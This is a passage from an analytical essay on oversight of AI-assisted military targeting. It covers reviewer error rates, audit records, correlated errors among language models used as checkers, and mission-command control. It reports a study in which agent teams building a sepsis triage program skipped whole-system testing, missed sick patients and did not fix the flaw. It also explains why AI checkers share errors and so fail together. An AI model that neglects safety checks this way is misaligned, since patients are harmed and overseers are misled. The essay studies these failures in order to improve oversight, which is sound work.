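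Reviewers can make mistakes too. Suppose 40 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch half of them but also reject 5 per cent of the 960 good ones. They will stop 20 bad strikes and 48 good ones. For a warehouse, a wrong rejection probably delays the strike by a day while someone looks again. For a rocket launcher about to fire on a barracks, it could lead to more deaths than the check prevents, which is another reason to match the review to the target.

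The more dangerous mistake is to replace a correct target with a wrong one, as the gunship crew did at the Kunduz hospital in 2015. Commanders can reduce this risk by letting a reviewer stop an attack but not redirect it. If the reviewer thinks the real target is the next building, that building should go through the whole process as a new nomination.

Reviewers also need to know that stopping an attack will not harm their careers, or it will carry the same stigma that American crews attached to returning with bombs. An overseer can survey reviewers anonymously and compare the later promotions of those who stopped attacks with those of their colleagues. But officers may give the survey the answers their commander wants, and a unit that stops only a few attacks a year will not provide enough cases for the comparison to show much. What the headquarters counts is more revealing. If its daily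 briefing lists targets struck and minutes saved but no mistakes caught, reviewers will conclude that catching mistakes matters less to their commanders.

US leaders have emphasized speed. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed the Department of War (2026) AI strategy on 9 January and addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders and top commanders. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was writing about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast it conducts strikes, but an officer who has read the strategy might reasonably wonder how a superior would judge a pause before approving a strike.

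### A record of who knew what

A good record would show what the software recommended, which sources the reviewer opened, what the reviewer concluded, who objected and who decided. It should also show what the reviewer thought before seeing the software's answer, because people often abandon a correct judgement when a machine disagrees. Auditors can test the record by picking past strikes and trying to reconstruct each decision from it. They should look especially at disagreements and check whether the person who gave way had been right.

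People can defeat this by pasting the same sentence into every file or raising their doubts by phone. Investigators needed both the chat messages and the cockpit recordings to trace how the warning about children in Uruzgan became weaker. Auditors therefore need the original messages as well as the summaries.

Few rules now require such a record or force anyone to act on it. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found requirements for human oversight scattered across supplementary documents, which left each programme office to interpret them.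 An office that wants logs good enough for an audit would be wise to require them in the contract.

### Could a second AI be the checker?

A second AI could examine 1,000 targets at length without 42 shifts of human reviewers. It would be a good check if it made different mistakes from the first, but research on language models suggests that different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting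 errors of three companies' models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Adding models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that on open-ended questions, correlations between pairs of models seriously understated how often all the models failed at once. An overseer should therefore directly count how often the whole panel fails together.

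Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

**chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, the 1 per cent would rise to 4.2 per cent for the same family and 3.3 per cent for different families. Halving each model's error rate would help more than changing families, reducing the same-family figure to 2.0 per cent. In the tests themselves, choosing a checker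 from another family made little or no difference to how often both models accepted a false claim.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An examiner gives each model separately a statement and its opposite, such as that a building is still a barracks and that it no longer is. A model that labels both true must be wrong about one. However, the test will not catch two models that rely on the same outdated record, because both will consistently answer that the building is a barracks.

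These studies used text questions, not drone video or target files, so their figures may not carry over to targeting. They still suggest that a second AI should get different data, such as recent satellite images, and not just come from a different manufacturer.

Armies should also avoid relying on a majority vote of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If any disagreement had sent the question to a person, the only errors missed would have been on the few questions where every model gave the same wrong answer. For strikes, disagreement from one model could send a target to the 20-minute review. This would cause false alarms, and too many would mean the system needed the 42 shifts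 after all.

AI agents that work as a team may also check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to choose between a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost limit that made that goal impossible to meet. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager gave eight agents one part each to write.

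With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or fix the problem once they saw it. Across the five models in the study, those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. They explained less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender, where it was 3 to 17 points.

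Telling the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and none of the tasks involved weapons. But the failure resembles the Quang Tri strike of 4 July 1972, when the airmen and the ground commander each trusted that the other had checked. If an army divides targeting among several AI agents, it should give one of them, or preferably a person, the job of checking the whole attack.

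### Control at the level of command

Another answer is to stop reviewing individual targets and move human control up to the commander, who decides what the machines may attack, where, and at what risk. *Meaningful Human Command* argues for this by analogy with mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. It argues that having a person supervise every action removes the speed that made the machine worth having, and that supervision becomes impossible once the enemy jams the link.

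The analogy is weakest on trust and shared understanding, which matter most when armies delegate to officers. The paper's table of mission-command principles lists mutual trust as not applying to machines and shared understanding as applying only in part. A lieutenant who is ordered to attack a barracks and finds a school there will probably realize that the commander would not want it attacked, but software may not make that inference.

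Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, which supports part of the case for command. A commander who does not check each truck may still control the campaign. But Chin and colleagues also hold that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander who never learns which strikes were mistakes lacks this loop, and the officers who ran the sensors in Laos were often in that position.

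An overseer can test this by measuring how long news of a wrong strike takes to reach someone who can change the orders. The inquiry's findings on the Minab strike reached Central Command in April, after American forces had carried out most of their strikes. A commander could shorten this delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a pause. For example, after one confirmed strike on a school because of an outdated record, the commander could suspend attacks on all buildings whose records are more than a year old until someone checks those records against new images. Attacks on launchers and ships could continue. This rule would not have saved the children at Minab, but it could have protected people in other buildings with outdated records.
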